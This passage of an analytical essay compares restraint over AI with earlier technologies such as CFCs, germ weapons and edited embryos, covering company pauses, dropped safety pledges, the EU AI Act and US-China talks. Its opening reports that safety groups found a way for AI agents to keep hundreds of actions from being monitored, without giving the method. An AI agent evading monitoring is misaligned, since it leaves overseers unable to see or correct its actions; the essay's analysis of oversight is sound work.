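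OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. In October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported that in a review earlier in the year they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, The Straits Times reported.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The models of rivalry predict the most dangerous behaviour in close races, which is when the new policy would no longer have Anthropic pause. Anthropic could answer that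 if it paused alone, a less careful company would take the lead.

Governments have done little to bind AI companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission legal powers over the makers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The Commission can demand information from them, order them to reduce serious risks, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act applies mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, and the incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. An amendment in July also postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027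 and August 2028.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The White House said the dialogue would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

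Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips in the same week, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Like uranium, such chips are hard to make and give governments something to control. But China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy, apparently because it is trying to make its own.

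People can read these events as a system correcting itself. The companies disclosed the breaches, gave up weeks of valuable work and repaired their defences. Two rival governments opened a channel for warnings before an AI accident caused a crisis between them. Earlier industries learned to prevent disasters in much the same way.

A less hopeful reading is that each correction came only after someone's computers had been breached, and that the companies at fault mostly chose their own remedies. None of the pauses applied to competitors. The EU's fines are an exception, since a company cannot opt out of them without leaving the European market, but elsewhere restraint still depends on companies wanting to be careful.

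Both readings fit what happened in 2026, but they imply different outcomes next time. An 11-day pause does not show whether a company would stop for a year, or whether it could repair a failure that did irreversible damage.

### When restraint held

The table compares the six cases.

| Technology | Who could defect | Main gain | Could others see it? | Substitute | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
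| CFCs | Dozens of producers, later small factories too | Lower costs | Yes, from air samples | Yes, at modest cost | Since 1989, with a breach from about 2012 to 2019 |
| Germ weapons | Dozens of states, some small groups | A secret weapon | Rarely | Nuclear or conventional weapons | Since 1975 for most states; the Soviet Union never complied |
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | A few months' lead | Usually, by colleagues | Safer strains and laboratories | Seven months, followed by rules that loosened |
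| Edited embryos | Many clinics and laboratories | Fame, or a wish to help | Sometimes, by colleagues | Embryo testing, for most couples | Three years before the first births |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Prestige, cheaper drugs or a supposed weapon | Few warning signs | Chemical synthesis | Since 2024, untested |
| Advanced AI | A few companies, with others close behind | Money and military power | Partly | None that rivals accept | Days or weeks at a time |

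Restraint was strongest where people had an acceptable substitute and gained little by cheating. The CFC case is the best example, and the brief pause before Asilomar also fits. Having few actors helped in both cases, but it did not protect the Biological Weapons Convention, which one of its sponsors violated for 17 years. Knowing about a breach is also not enough to stop it. He Jiankui's colleagues knew what he was doing, but nobody with the power to stop him acted in time.

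Detection mattered more for correcting violations. Air samples exposed the illegal CFC factories, and production fell soon afterwards. Soviet scientists kept developing biological weapons for a decade after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak because nobody could prove what they were doing. AI falls between these two cases, since outsiders can see what a released model does but learn about its training mostly from the company that made it.

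The comparison cannot show which condition matters most. A good substitute makes cheating less attractive, so these two conditions usually appear together, and six cases are too few to separate their effects. Selection is also a problem because states tend to join treaties they already have little reason to break.

People remember these cases partly because they were successes or scandals. Many older bans are less well known. In 1899, governments at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, and not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. The balloon ban lapsed, and both sides used gas in the First World War. Some violations may also remain undiscovered, and scientists may have quietly abandoned dangerous projects before anyone else heard of them. Nobody knows which of these omissions is larger, so these cases are not a reliable guide to how often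 restraint succeeds.

Even a fair sample would need to be much larger. If four randomly chosen attempts had all avoided devastation, that would rule out only failure rates above 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

None of these technologies has been both very easy to use and able to devastate civilization. CFCs could have done enormous damage, but only over decades and through the actions of millions of people. Soviet germ weapons needed a large state programme, and creating mirror bacteria may cost half a billion dollars. An edited embryo endangers very few people. The cases are therefore useful evidence about how societies restrain states, companies and professional scientists, but much weaker evidence about whether partial control could survive something like Bostrom's easy bomb, because preventing its use would require the cooperation of almost everyone alive.
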